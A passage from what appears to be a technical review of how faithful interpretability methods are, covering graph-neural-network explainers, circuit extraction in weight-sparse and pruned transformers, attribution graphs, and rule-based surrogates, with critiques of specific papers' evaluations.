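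Chen and colleagues averaged each method's scores over five subgraph sizes, from half of the graph down to a tenth. SeeExplainer has no setting for size, and its score was nearly identical at all five levels, so it presumably returned the same subgraph each time. They describe this as excellent stability but don't report how large its subgraphs were. If these contained most of the graph while the other methods were limited to a tenth, size alone could account for much of SeeExplainer's lead.

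Chen and colleagues' evidence that edges work together has the same problem. They scored the blocks of edges and the links between blocks separately, then compared the sum of the two scores with the score of the full explanation. The full explanation scored higher than the sum in 11 of 20 cases and lower in the other nine, so this kind of joint effect is not consistent across cases.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, control for size by comparing every explanation with an equal number of random edges. They tested eight graph models on eight datasets in which the model classifies single nodes, such as papers in a citation network. For each node they considered everything within two steps and scored an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ by

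$$s_{uv}=\left\lVert\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial x_u}\right\rVert+\left\lVert\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial x_v}\right\rVert,$$

where $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the features of the two nodes and the logit is the model's score for its predicted class. They took the top 10% of edges as the explanation, computed its characterisation score, and subtracted the score for random edges. A result of 0 means that the gradients were no better than chance, and they multiply all results by 100.

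The average was 31 for GFT, a model pretrained on many kinds of graph, 27 for GraphSAGE and 24 for GIT, another pretrained model. The other five models averaged 14 or less. For one of these, GraphMAE, the result was only 1.2 on Tolokers, a network of crowd workers. The explainer was the same throughout, so a good result on one model does not guarantee a good result on another.

The comparison with random edges partly corrects for damage to the graph, because random deletions damage it too, but not in the same way. Suppose a node has five neighbours, each with 20 further neighbours. Of the 105 edges within two steps, only five touch the node itself. A random tenth of the edges has only about a 40% chance of including any of these five, while the gradients will probably rank all five highly because nearby nodes usually affect the prediction most. A rule that picked the closest edges would then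 also do better than random deletion, without any information about what the model had learned. Comparing the gradients with random edges at the same distance from the node would be a stricter test.

The formula also bases an edge's score on the nodes at its ends, so an edge between two important neighbours of the node gets a high score even if the model hardly uses it. A reader would then see a triangle in the explanation and might think the model had recognised one.

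## Deletion tests on circuits in trained models

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for a task by ablating everything outside it. For a circuit with a few dozen nodes, that means ablating nearly the whole model. The remaining parts then receive inputs unlike any in training, so they may behave differently than they do in the intact model.

### Smaller circuits in weight-sparse models

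The most encouraging results come from Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right continuation. They repeated the search in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicts code about equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, and the ratio was similar at other target losses.

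These circuits passed the sufficiency test, but the necessity test is more informative because the search had optimised only for sufficiency. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the few nodes in a circuit, performance on the task dropped severely.

The search also rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the model, so a circuit that avoids the model's mistakes gets a better score than one that reproduces them. After the search, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the circuit's logits because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

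### A circuit that predicts the model's mistakes

One of the tasks is to close a list in Python with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit for it in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 adds these channels together and averages the result over all the tokens so far. It attends to every token equally, because its queries are close to zero and its keys are constant. It writes the average to a single channel, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth.
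3. A head in layer 4 uses the list depth as its query. This head has an attention sink, a learned amount of attention that goes to no token. Only a large enough depth outweighs the sink, and then the head raises the score for two closing brackets.

The list depth is really the density of opening brackets, which suggests two ways to fool the model. The numbers below are invented, with a cutoff of 0.07:

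| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Both tricks caused errors in the full, unpruned model. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a deletion score, because the model was intact and the explanation predicted errors that nobody had selected it to predict. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, but that result is less specific, since a model could do badly on long lists for other reasons.

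The description is readable partly because Gao and colleagues simplified it. They left out a layer 3 head that amplifies the list depth and scaled up the layer 2 signal instead. To check this, they replaced the head's contribution with a multiple of the layer 2 signal throughout the training data. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so the simplification misses a bit less than a fifth of the contribution's effect. The description also omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

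Gao and colleagues also tried to apply an explanation from the sparse model to an existing dense model, using the bridges that translate activations between them. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. When translated through the bridges, this change made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The quotation mark result shows that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that affects its output, but not that it uses the same circuit.

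### Circuits that the full model does not use

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme published a replication of Gao and colleagues' work, using models trained on simple English stories. The replication used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of the task with Mary and John, and choosing a full stop or a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The main result mostly held up, and the circuits also looked interpretable.

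The researcher then changed the first task into a nonsense one, in which the required next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word an average probability of about 95%. About 10 nodes did as well on the real task. The larger size suggests that the search's results do depend on what the model has learned. But the full model has no mechanism for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the 30-node circuit from parts that do other things, and without the comparison this circuit could be mistaken for a mechanism the model had learned.

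The circuits for the real tasks also differed internally from the full model. One head in the full model attends from the last word to the name, but in a circuit for the pronoun task it attends to all words equally, because the search removed the nodes that control its attention. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone reading this circuit would not learn that the full model locates the name.

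Individual nodes also changed roles. In one circuit, a node distinguishes questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question. An easy-to-read label such as "question detector" would therefore be accurate only for the circuit.

A further experiment showed that such differences can affect predictions. The prompts had the form "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", and the next word had to match the first name. The search used only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules fit those prompts equally well:

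| First name | Second name | Correct word | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rita | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Rita | him | him | him |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |
| Leo | Jose | him | him | her |

The full model was correct on about 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't be relying on the second rule alone. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On same-gender prompts, many of those 77 circuits gave the correct word a probability close to zero, as the second rule would. All 77 had passed the same sufficiency test, and only chance determined which rule a run found.

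### Ablation, normalisation and cancellation

The researcher who ran the replication blamed the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. The replication also set the activations of deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their mean values. The researcher had switched to zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, and later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. With mean ablation, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

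Gao and colleagues had already defended mean ablation by arguing that unfamiliar activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help it, so the method is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. The nonsense task is a reason not to rely on this argument, at least when ablating with zeros, because a search through many possible circuits can find the rare cases in which the damage helps. Gao and colleagues also concede that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires that any node outside the circuit can take its value from an unrelated text without affecting performance, and that nodes with the same claimed meaning are interchangeable.

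Part of the problem may come from layer normalisation, which divides a model's activations by their overall size. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 50 nodes each contribute 0.1 towards the right answer and the activations have a size of 10. The total contribution is 5 before normalisation and 0.5 after it. If a circuit keeps only five of these nodes, the total before normalisation falls to 0.5. But if the size of the activations also falls to 1, the total after normalisation is still 0.5, so the five nodes appear to contribute as much as all 50.

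In the replication, the researcher prevented this by dividing the circuit's activations by the sizes from the full model. Reaching a given loss then took much larger circuits. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Freezing the normalisation removes one source of unfair advantage, but it evidently does not make the circuit faithful.

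In a comment on the replication, another researcher described a similar problem in other work. A search can choose which nodes to delete so that their effects cancel out, as those of B and C did in the earlier three-component example. The researcher proposed deleting random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Either would disrupt the cancellation. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in individual inputs, so the researcher's group makes it choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs.

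### Testing one weight at a time

Whether sparse training makes a model more readable is a separate question from whether the pruning method works, and one can study it without extracting any circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, delete a single weight, collect the places in a text where the predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes them. The rule is a small Python function $f$. If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight is active only where the rule holds, then

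$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They compute the same quantity where the rule does not hold and call it the inverse. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. For example, a rule with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2 scores 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of the text. For the results below, the average score also had to be reliably high across ten samples of text not used to choose the rule.

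| Model | Training text | Interpretable share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | General text | 0.4% |

The two models from the replication give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's share of interpretable weights is about six times the other model's, but more than 90% of its nonzero weights are still not interpretable. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and nobody tested whether people find them useful.

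Ordinary models are harder to interpret in this way because many of their connections serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer and computes the direct effect of every unit on every other, which gives 331 million effective weights from 2.9 million parameters. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct prediction after "IN" is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, and other parts of the model normally outweigh it.

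In that model, deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raises it by 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. A deletion test can thus remove many irrelevant connections and still leave something a person couldn't read. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents sparse training as a straightforward but very compute-intensive way to rule out irrelevant connections.

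### Pruning an image classifier after training

Removing weights from an existing model produces a sparse model with less compute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether removing weights also makes circuits simpler in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. The main model classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, trained it further to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 categories. Each circuit had to reproduce whether the model assigns an image to that category.

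The extraction avoids several problems in the replication. It targets the model's own decision rather than the true label. When a layer normalises its activations, it divides them by at least their size in the full model, so deleting some nodes can't amplify the rest. Zhang also compares circuits only after trimming them to equal agreement with their models. Without the limit on normalisation, the dense model's circuits lost far more agreement than those of the model with 90% of its weights removed, which could make pruned models look simpler than they are.

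| Weights removed | Nodes in an average circuit | Share of the remaining weights that feed the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The circuits of the pruned models contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those of the dense model, but this does not show that they were more interpretable, because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The pruned circuits had slightly more nodes, which are the units a reader has to understand, and circuits for different categories shared at least as many nodes as before. A circuit with 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes has about 11,000 nodes, so neither the dense nor the pruned circuits are anywhere near readable.

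Zhang then tested whether the circuits contain what each decision depends on. Removing 70% of the weights without further training lowered the probabilities the model gave to the correct categories. Restoring only the removed weights inside a category's own circuit reversed 93% of this drop, measured in log-probability and summed over all categories. Restoring the same number of weights from other categories' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator, the removal lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring its circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. These results are good evidence that the dense circuits are faithful, despite their size.

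The finding doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse during training and could organise their computation accordingly. Zhang suggests that this explains the difference but has not tested it by training a sparse vision transformer from scratch.

### Several circuits for the same task

The 77 circuits in the replication followed at least two different rules. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, search deliberately for circuits that differ as much as possible. After finding one set of edges $R$, they repeat the search with a penalty on using those edges again:

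$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 if the new search is likely to keep edge $e$. The loss also rewards correct answers, few edges, and poor performance by the rest of the model.

On the task with Mary and John, this gave two circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It is small, but about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share.

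They conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that several circuits can pass the test. Deleting the first circuit from the full model left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy fell to 46%. The second circuit works when the rest of the model is switched off, but apparently not when only the first circuit is deleted. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit are essential or the other active components interfere.

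The circuits from 20 runs with the penalty seem to share a core. All of them contained the same 11 edges, whereas random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edges in common. These 11 edges alone gave an accuracy of over 90%, and three of them alone gave 86.7%. The three edges form a path from the input through the first MLP and a head in a late layer to the output.

Wang and colleagues found that this head is one of those that push against the correct name. In the three-edge circuit, no input directs the head's attention, so it should attend to all words equally and lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. John occurs twice and Mary once, so the circuit would favor Mary. If this is right, the circuit is very easy to read but doesn't describe how the full model uses the head, which normally attends to particular words.

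Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. Deleting any one of its three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but deleting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is odd for edges in a single chain, because deleting one should already break the chain. With all three edges forbidden, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but it did find good ones when the prompts were split by whether they mention Mary or John first.

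The amount of disagreement depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, the mask method of Bhaskar and colleagues, with two different targets:

| Target | Smallest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct name | 6% | 35 | 644 |
| The model's probabilities for all words | 34% | 226 | 787 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the second target retains edges with no role in the task, which makes the circuits look more stable than they are. But matching the model's full output is closer to what faithfulness means, and far fewer circuits do so by accident. Even so, two runs may have only a third of their edges in common, so a single circuit diagram still leaves out alternatives that score about as well.

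### Circuits that depend on the prompts

The choice of prompts can change a circuit as much as the choice of target. Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as global rather than dependent on individual examples, but each one comes from prompts for a single narrow task. When they checked nodes from the quotation-mark circuit across the full training text, some kept exactly the same meaning and others did not.

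Rai and colleagues, who had found that one circuit can combine the mechanisms for two tasks, also varied the prompts within a task. They changed the number of people in a sentence, for instance, or used single letters in place of names. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit from one was as faithful on the other as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. The table combines their results for three models:

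| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 136 pairs, 43 transferred both ways, but 101 of the pairs come from the task with boxes, so the total mostly reflects that task. Even a small drop counts as a failure if it is larger than the noise, but some drops were large. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

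Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They calculate how much each edge contributes to the answer on every prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and extract a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by checking how well each circuit works on the other clusters. If the hypotheses are right, each circuit describes its own prompts more accurately than a single circuit would, but the reader has to understand several circuits.

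### How researchers have validated attribution graphs

An attribution graph matches the model's output by construction, so that match can't validate the graph. Researchers instead change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their graph for the acronym "NDAG".

Such tests are more convincing if the researcher decides beforehand what would count as failure. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an example by Hanna and Ameisen, who studied whether language models plan rhymes. They would call a feature part of a plan only if it represented the rhyming word before the model wrote it and if changing the feature affected whether the model wrote that word.

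In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a text prompt in four denoising steps. Each graph explains the activity of one feature at one position and step. To test a graph, they strengthen, weaken or reverse some of its features during generation and look at the finished image. Only the MLPs that contain those features run through the transcoder, and the rest of the model runs unchanged.

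In ten of these experiments, annotators compared images with and without the intervention and answered a multiple-choice question, without knowing which image was which. Five experiments had three annotators, who agreed well, and the other five had only one. One experiment aimed to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Intervening on features from the graph succeeded more often than intervening on the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on an equal number of features chosen because they tend to be active together with the target.

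The comparison with co-active features shows that the graph adds information beyond a list of related features, but it doesn't confirm every edge. The graphs cover 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so a change to a feature can reach the image by routes that no graph includes. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs and kept the graphs that suggested a testable idea, so the examples are not a random sample. They chose them before they knew whether the intervention would succeed, which at least avoids reporting only the successes.

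The researcher who ran the replication expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, because the method used to shorten the graphs doesn't search for whatever gives the right answer. One could test this by looking for cases like the same-gender prompts, where a graph clearly predicts what the model will do on a new prompt and the model does something else.

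## Whether distillation keeps the patterns experts recognise

Specialists knew of some important patterns before anyone distilled or pruned the models that use them. Chemists associate nitro groups and aromatic rings with mutagenicity, and researchers had traced several circuits in GPT-2 small by hand. A distilled or pruned model is easier for a specialist to read if it contains these patterns. But if one is missing, the specialist can't tell from the simplified model alone whether the original didn't use it or the simplification removed it.

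### A linear imitation of a GNN

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GNNAnatomy*, distil a GNN into a single linear layer. Its inputs describe how often each graphlet, a small connected shape, occurs in a graph. There are two such shapes with three nodes, six with four and 21 with five, which makes 29 inputs. Each input $f_k$ is the number of times shape $k$ occurs, divided by the number of all shapes of the same size. The student (the imitating model) computes

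$$p = \text{softmax}(Wf + b),$$

and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to the class probabilities of the GNN, its teacher. To explain class $c$, the method averages $W_{ck} f_k$ over the graphs of that class and reports the shape with the highest average, along with other shapes that tend to occur with it.

On BA-2Motif, whose graphs contain either a house or a ring of five nodes, the method returns a triangle for the house graphs. The house has five nodes, so it was also among the 29 shapes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the GNN needs only the triangle and warn that it might classify any new graph containing a triangle as a house graph.

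This may well be true, but the student's weights can't be used to establish it, because triangles and houses occur in the same graphs. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the triangle makes up 1 in 50 of the three-node shapes in a house graph, the house makes up 1 in 500 of the five-node shapes, and neither occurs in a ring graph. Adding 2 to the score for "house" then takes a weight of 100 on the triangle or 1,000 on the house, and both give identical predictions. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so it would put most of the weight on the triangle even if the GNN responded only to complete houses.

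Lu and colleagues retrained the student ten times, each time on the triangle and 15 randomly chosen shapes. The method returned the triangle in five runs and a triangle with one extra edge in the other five. They also report a high fidelity+ for the triangle. But removing a triangle from a house destroys the house too, so neither result distinguishes between the two explanations. Cutting the bottom edge of the house would, since it leaves the triangle intact. If the GNN still predicts "house" after that cut, the triangle is enough for the prediction.

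Two surrogates that explain single predictions, DnX (Distill n' Explain) and FastDnX, did poorly in Proszewska and colleagues' benchmark.

### Rules that match the GNN but not the molecules

Logical rules can describe more than a linear student can, such as a class that requires two patterns together. Two earlier methods of this kind, GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, turn parts of graphs into abstract concepts, learn a formula over them, and then show the reader a subgraph for each concept. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that these methods measure agreement with the GNN before this last step, so someone who applies the formula to the subgraphs may get quite different predictions.

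Their alternative, data-grounded fidelity, tests the explanation in the form the reader receives. For each test graph, they check which of the subgraphs it contains and then evaluate the rule for each class. A prediction counts as correct only if exactly one class's rule holds and the GNN predicted that class. They weight the classes so that the larger one doesn't dominate. The table gives the percentages for both ways of scoring:

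| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, subgraphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, subgraphs | LogicXGNN, subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | No rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-B | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

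GraphTrail's largest drop is on BBBP, a dataset about whether molecules can enter the brain from the blood. No molecule in the dataset contains any of GraphTrail's subgraphs, so its rule never applies and every molecule gets the default class. This is correct for all of one class and none of the other, so the score is exactly 50%.

Some of the damage comes from a programming error in GraphTrail, which combines two versions of each fragment as if both listed the atoms in the same order. A comment in the code marks this as incorrect. The error can produce chemically impossible fragments, such as a ring with a hydrogen atom in it. GraphTrail's developers told Geng and colleagues that it doesn't affect the published fidelity, because they compute fidelity before this step. The formula may therefore describe the GNN well, but readers can't recover it from the fragments.

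GLGExplainer's fragments are real, but each represents a cluster of explanations that may have little in common. On the Mutagenicity dataset, the fragment for one class is part of a fragment for the other, so the rules for both classes can hold for the same molecule.

Geng and colleagues overstate one case, GraphTrail's performance on Mutagenicity. They write in their introduction that its fidelity in concept space is 66% and that none of its fragments is valid. In their own results, fidelity is 74% in concept space and falls to 66% only after the switch to subgraphs, and 62% of the fragments are valid.

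### How LogicXGNN ties rules to subgraphs

For a GNN with $L$ layers, LogicXGNN takes the neighbourhood within $L$ steps of a node, which is what the GNN processes for that node, and computes a code for its shape, ignoring atom types. It then adds a few on-or-off values that summarise the GNN's vector for the node. To choose these values, it trains a decision tree to predict the GNN's output from the vectors of whole graphs, then applies the tree's thresholds to the vectors of single nodes. Each combination of a shape and a pattern of on-or-off values is a predicate, which is true of a graph if at least one node matches it.

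Another decision tree predicts the GNN's class from the predicates that are true of each graph. Every path through this tree becomes a clause, such as "contains $p_3$ but not $p_7$", and the clauses for a class form its rule. In a small example with five graphs and a one-layer GNN, the resulting rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if and only if some node has exactly two neighbours.

Finally, the method has to state what a predicate means in terms of atoms. It collects real neighbourhoods that match the predicate and, where the same shape occurs with different on-or-off values, fits a further tree to the atoms at each position. Positions that are interchangeable by symmetry count as one. For one predicate on BBBP, the resulting description has two cases:

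- There is exactly one oxygen atom at a certain position, and at least one of a given group of bonds joins carbon to oxygen.
- There is no oxygen atom at that position, at least two of those bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

The description is precise, but it doesn't name a functional group, so a chemist would have to work out whether it corresponds to one. Geng and colleagues report that all of LogicXGNN's fragments are valid, but a fragment counts as valid if it occurs in the dataset's molecules, even if it is only half a benzene ring. LogicXGNN copies its fragments from those molecules, so it will always score 100%.

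The printed rules are also harder to read than they need to be. On Mutagenicity, the rule for non-mutagenic molecules includes these two clauses:

$$(\neg p_2 \wedge \neg p_{20} \wedge \neg p_1) \vee (\neg p_2 \wedge \neg p_{20} \wedge p_1).$$

Whether $p_1$ is present makes no difference, so the expression reduces to $\neg p_2 \wedge \neg p_{20}$. Decision trees often produce such pairs, because a split can make the tree more confident without changing its answer. A chemist who looked up $p_1$ would be studying a pattern that has no effect on the rule's prediction there.

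The same problem weakens a result on BAMultiShapes, where the label depends on whether a graph contains two different shapes out of a house, a wheel and a grid. Geng and colleagues say that a depth-5 tree recovers two of the three pairs and a depth-10 tree recovers all three. They match the wheel and grid to the clause $p_{280} \wedge p_{113}$. But the depth-5 rules for the same class also include a clause that is identical except that $p_{113}$ is absent, so $p_{113}$ doesn't affect the prediction. The clause for the house and wheel does depend on both of its predicates.

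Even recovering the full labelling rule would not prove faithfulness, because the GNN classifies only 80.5% of these graphs correctly. On the same dataset, LogicXGNN reaches 100% fidelity for two other GNNs whose accuracy is 47.5%. Those GNNs presumably give nearly every graph the same label, which any rule learner can reproduce.

The comparison with the older methods remains useful because it tests the explanations that readers receive. It is less clear how much of these explanations readers can understand, because the headline scores are the best across several tree depths and the printed rules for IMDB-B have clauses with up to ten predicates.

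### Which chemical patterns reappear

Instead of training an imitation, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, look for known patterns in the GNN's own neurons. A neuron here is one coordinate of the node vectors. The method combines simple statements, such as "is a nitrogen atom" or "is next to an oxygen atom", and searches for the combination that best matches the nodes on which a neuron is active. Its score is

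$$\frac{\text{nodes in both}}{\text{nodes in either}} \times \text{share of the neuron's activation that falls on matching nodes}.$$

For example, suppose a neuron is active on four atoms, and a statement covers three of them and one other atom. The first factor is 3/5. If the three shared atoms account for 90% of the activation, the score is 0.54.

In a three-layer GIN trained on MUTAG, this search finds neurons for nitro groups and neurons for carbon rings. The ring neurons typically contribute much more to the prediction than the nitro neurons. Other neurons respond to patterns that have no chemical name. One responds to anything outside carbon rings and nitro groups, and another to atoms that have exactly one carbon neighbour and are neither fluorine nor chlorine. A list of textbook functional groups would omit these patterns, although some of them contribute to predictions of "not mutagenic".

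GNNAnatomy also reports a ring and a nitro-like shape on MUTAG, but its evidence is weaker. Lu and colleagues added a six-node ring to the list of shapes because chemists already considered it important. They also removed all atom types before training the GNN, so a nitro group is a node with two neighbours hanging off it, and any other group of that shape looks the same. They say the shape represents NO₂ and NH₂, but standard versions of MUTAG leave out hydrogen atoms, which reduces NH₂ to a single node.

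| Pattern | Neurons of the GIN | GNNAnatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | Found, in at least three neurons | Only its shape |
| Six-membered ring | Found, as a carbon ring | Found, after being added by hand |
| Aromatic bonding | Not distinguished from other carbon rings | Not distinguished from other rings |
| Amino group (NH₂) | Not reported | Reported, but not identifiable |

Finding nitro groups and rings in MUTAG is less of an achievement than it seems, because the dataset comes from a 1991 study by Debnath and colleagues of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, and both classes should be full of them. Lu and colleagues found rings with nitro groups attached in both mutagens and non-mutagens, though more in the mutagens. The GNN must therefore use something beyond their presence, such as their number. An explanation that marks one nitro group and one ring looks right to a chemist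 but omits what separates the classes.

The LogicXGNN paper illustrates how to apply a rule on the larger Mutagenicity dataset with a made-up rule that a molecule is mutagenic if it has both a nitro group and a six-carbon ring. The method did not learn this rule.

All these comparisons rely on a person recognising a shape. In *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, Finzel, Saranti and colleagues (2022) propose a more systematic method that learns one set of logical rules from an explainer's output and another from the output an expert would expect, then compares the two. They tried the rule learner on simulated relevance scores for symmetrical and asymmetrical figures, so the experiment doesn't show what any GNN learned. Comparing an explanation with an expert's expectations would also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

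### Pruned language models and heads found by hand

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, prune GPT-2 small until it can do one task and little else. Their method works like ACDC but removes whole heads and MLPs instead of edges. They replace each removed component with its average output, a constant (mean ablation). This produces a smaller, faster model instead of only a diagram of edges.

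They tested three tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand: completing a three-letter acronym, choosing between Mary and John, and continuing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The pruned models kept between 20% and 57% of the hand-found heads and at most 6% of the others. Converted to numbers of heads, averaged over five runs, the results are:

| Task | What the method could remove | Accuracy | Hand-found heads kept | Other heads kept |
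|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | Heads | 99.9% | 1.6 of 8 | 0.4 of 136 |
| Acronyms | Heads and MLPs | 78.6% | 3.2 of 8 | 0.8 of 136 |
| Names | Heads | 100% | 13.2 of 23 | 7.2 of 121 |
| Names | Heads and MLPs | 96.5% | 8.2 of 23 | 1.2 of 121 |
| Later year | Heads | 100% | 3 of 8 | 0 of 136 |
| Later year | Heads and MLPs | 99.8% | 2 of 8 | 0 of 136 |

(The percentages for the names task fit a list of 23 heads, slightly fewer than the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.)

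García-Carrasco and colleagues emphasise the low share of false positives, but this figure is low partly because so many heads are outside the hand-found circuits. In the names task with only heads removed, 6% of these outside heads survive, which is about seven heads, or roughly a third of all that remain. In the other rows, at most a fifth of the remaining heads are outside the hand-found circuits, and for the later-year task none are. Specialists would therefore recognise most of the surviving heads, but most of the heads they would look for are missing.

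García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest several reasons why some heads are missing. Some contribute very little, and earlier work on acronyms had shown that two or three of the eight heads give almost the full performance. The earlier studies also used different measures and kinds of ablation. Mean ablation also preserves any output that a head produces on every prompt, so the head can be left out of the subgraph while this constant output remains.

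The choice of prompts may have made this effect stronger in the names task. García-Carrasco and colleagues used a single sentence pattern, "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". In the pattern as printed, the correct name is always the second one mentioned, so a model can answer correctly without detecting which name is repeated. If the averages were computed separately for each word position, the constant that replaces a head could even carry the signal to copy the name from the second position. Heads that detect the repetition would then be unnecessary for these prompts, although GPT-2 small needs them when the order varies. Running the pruned model on sentences with the first two names in reverse order would show whether this happened.

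High accuracy is not evidence against such shortcuts. On the acronym task, the model with only heads removed was about nine percentage points more accurate than GPT-2 small, so it does not behave like the original. On the later-year task with zero ablation, accuracy returned to 100% when almost the whole model had been removed. García-Carrasco and colleagues think what remained probably always answered 99, which is later than any starting year in the dataset.

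### Heads that matter only as a group

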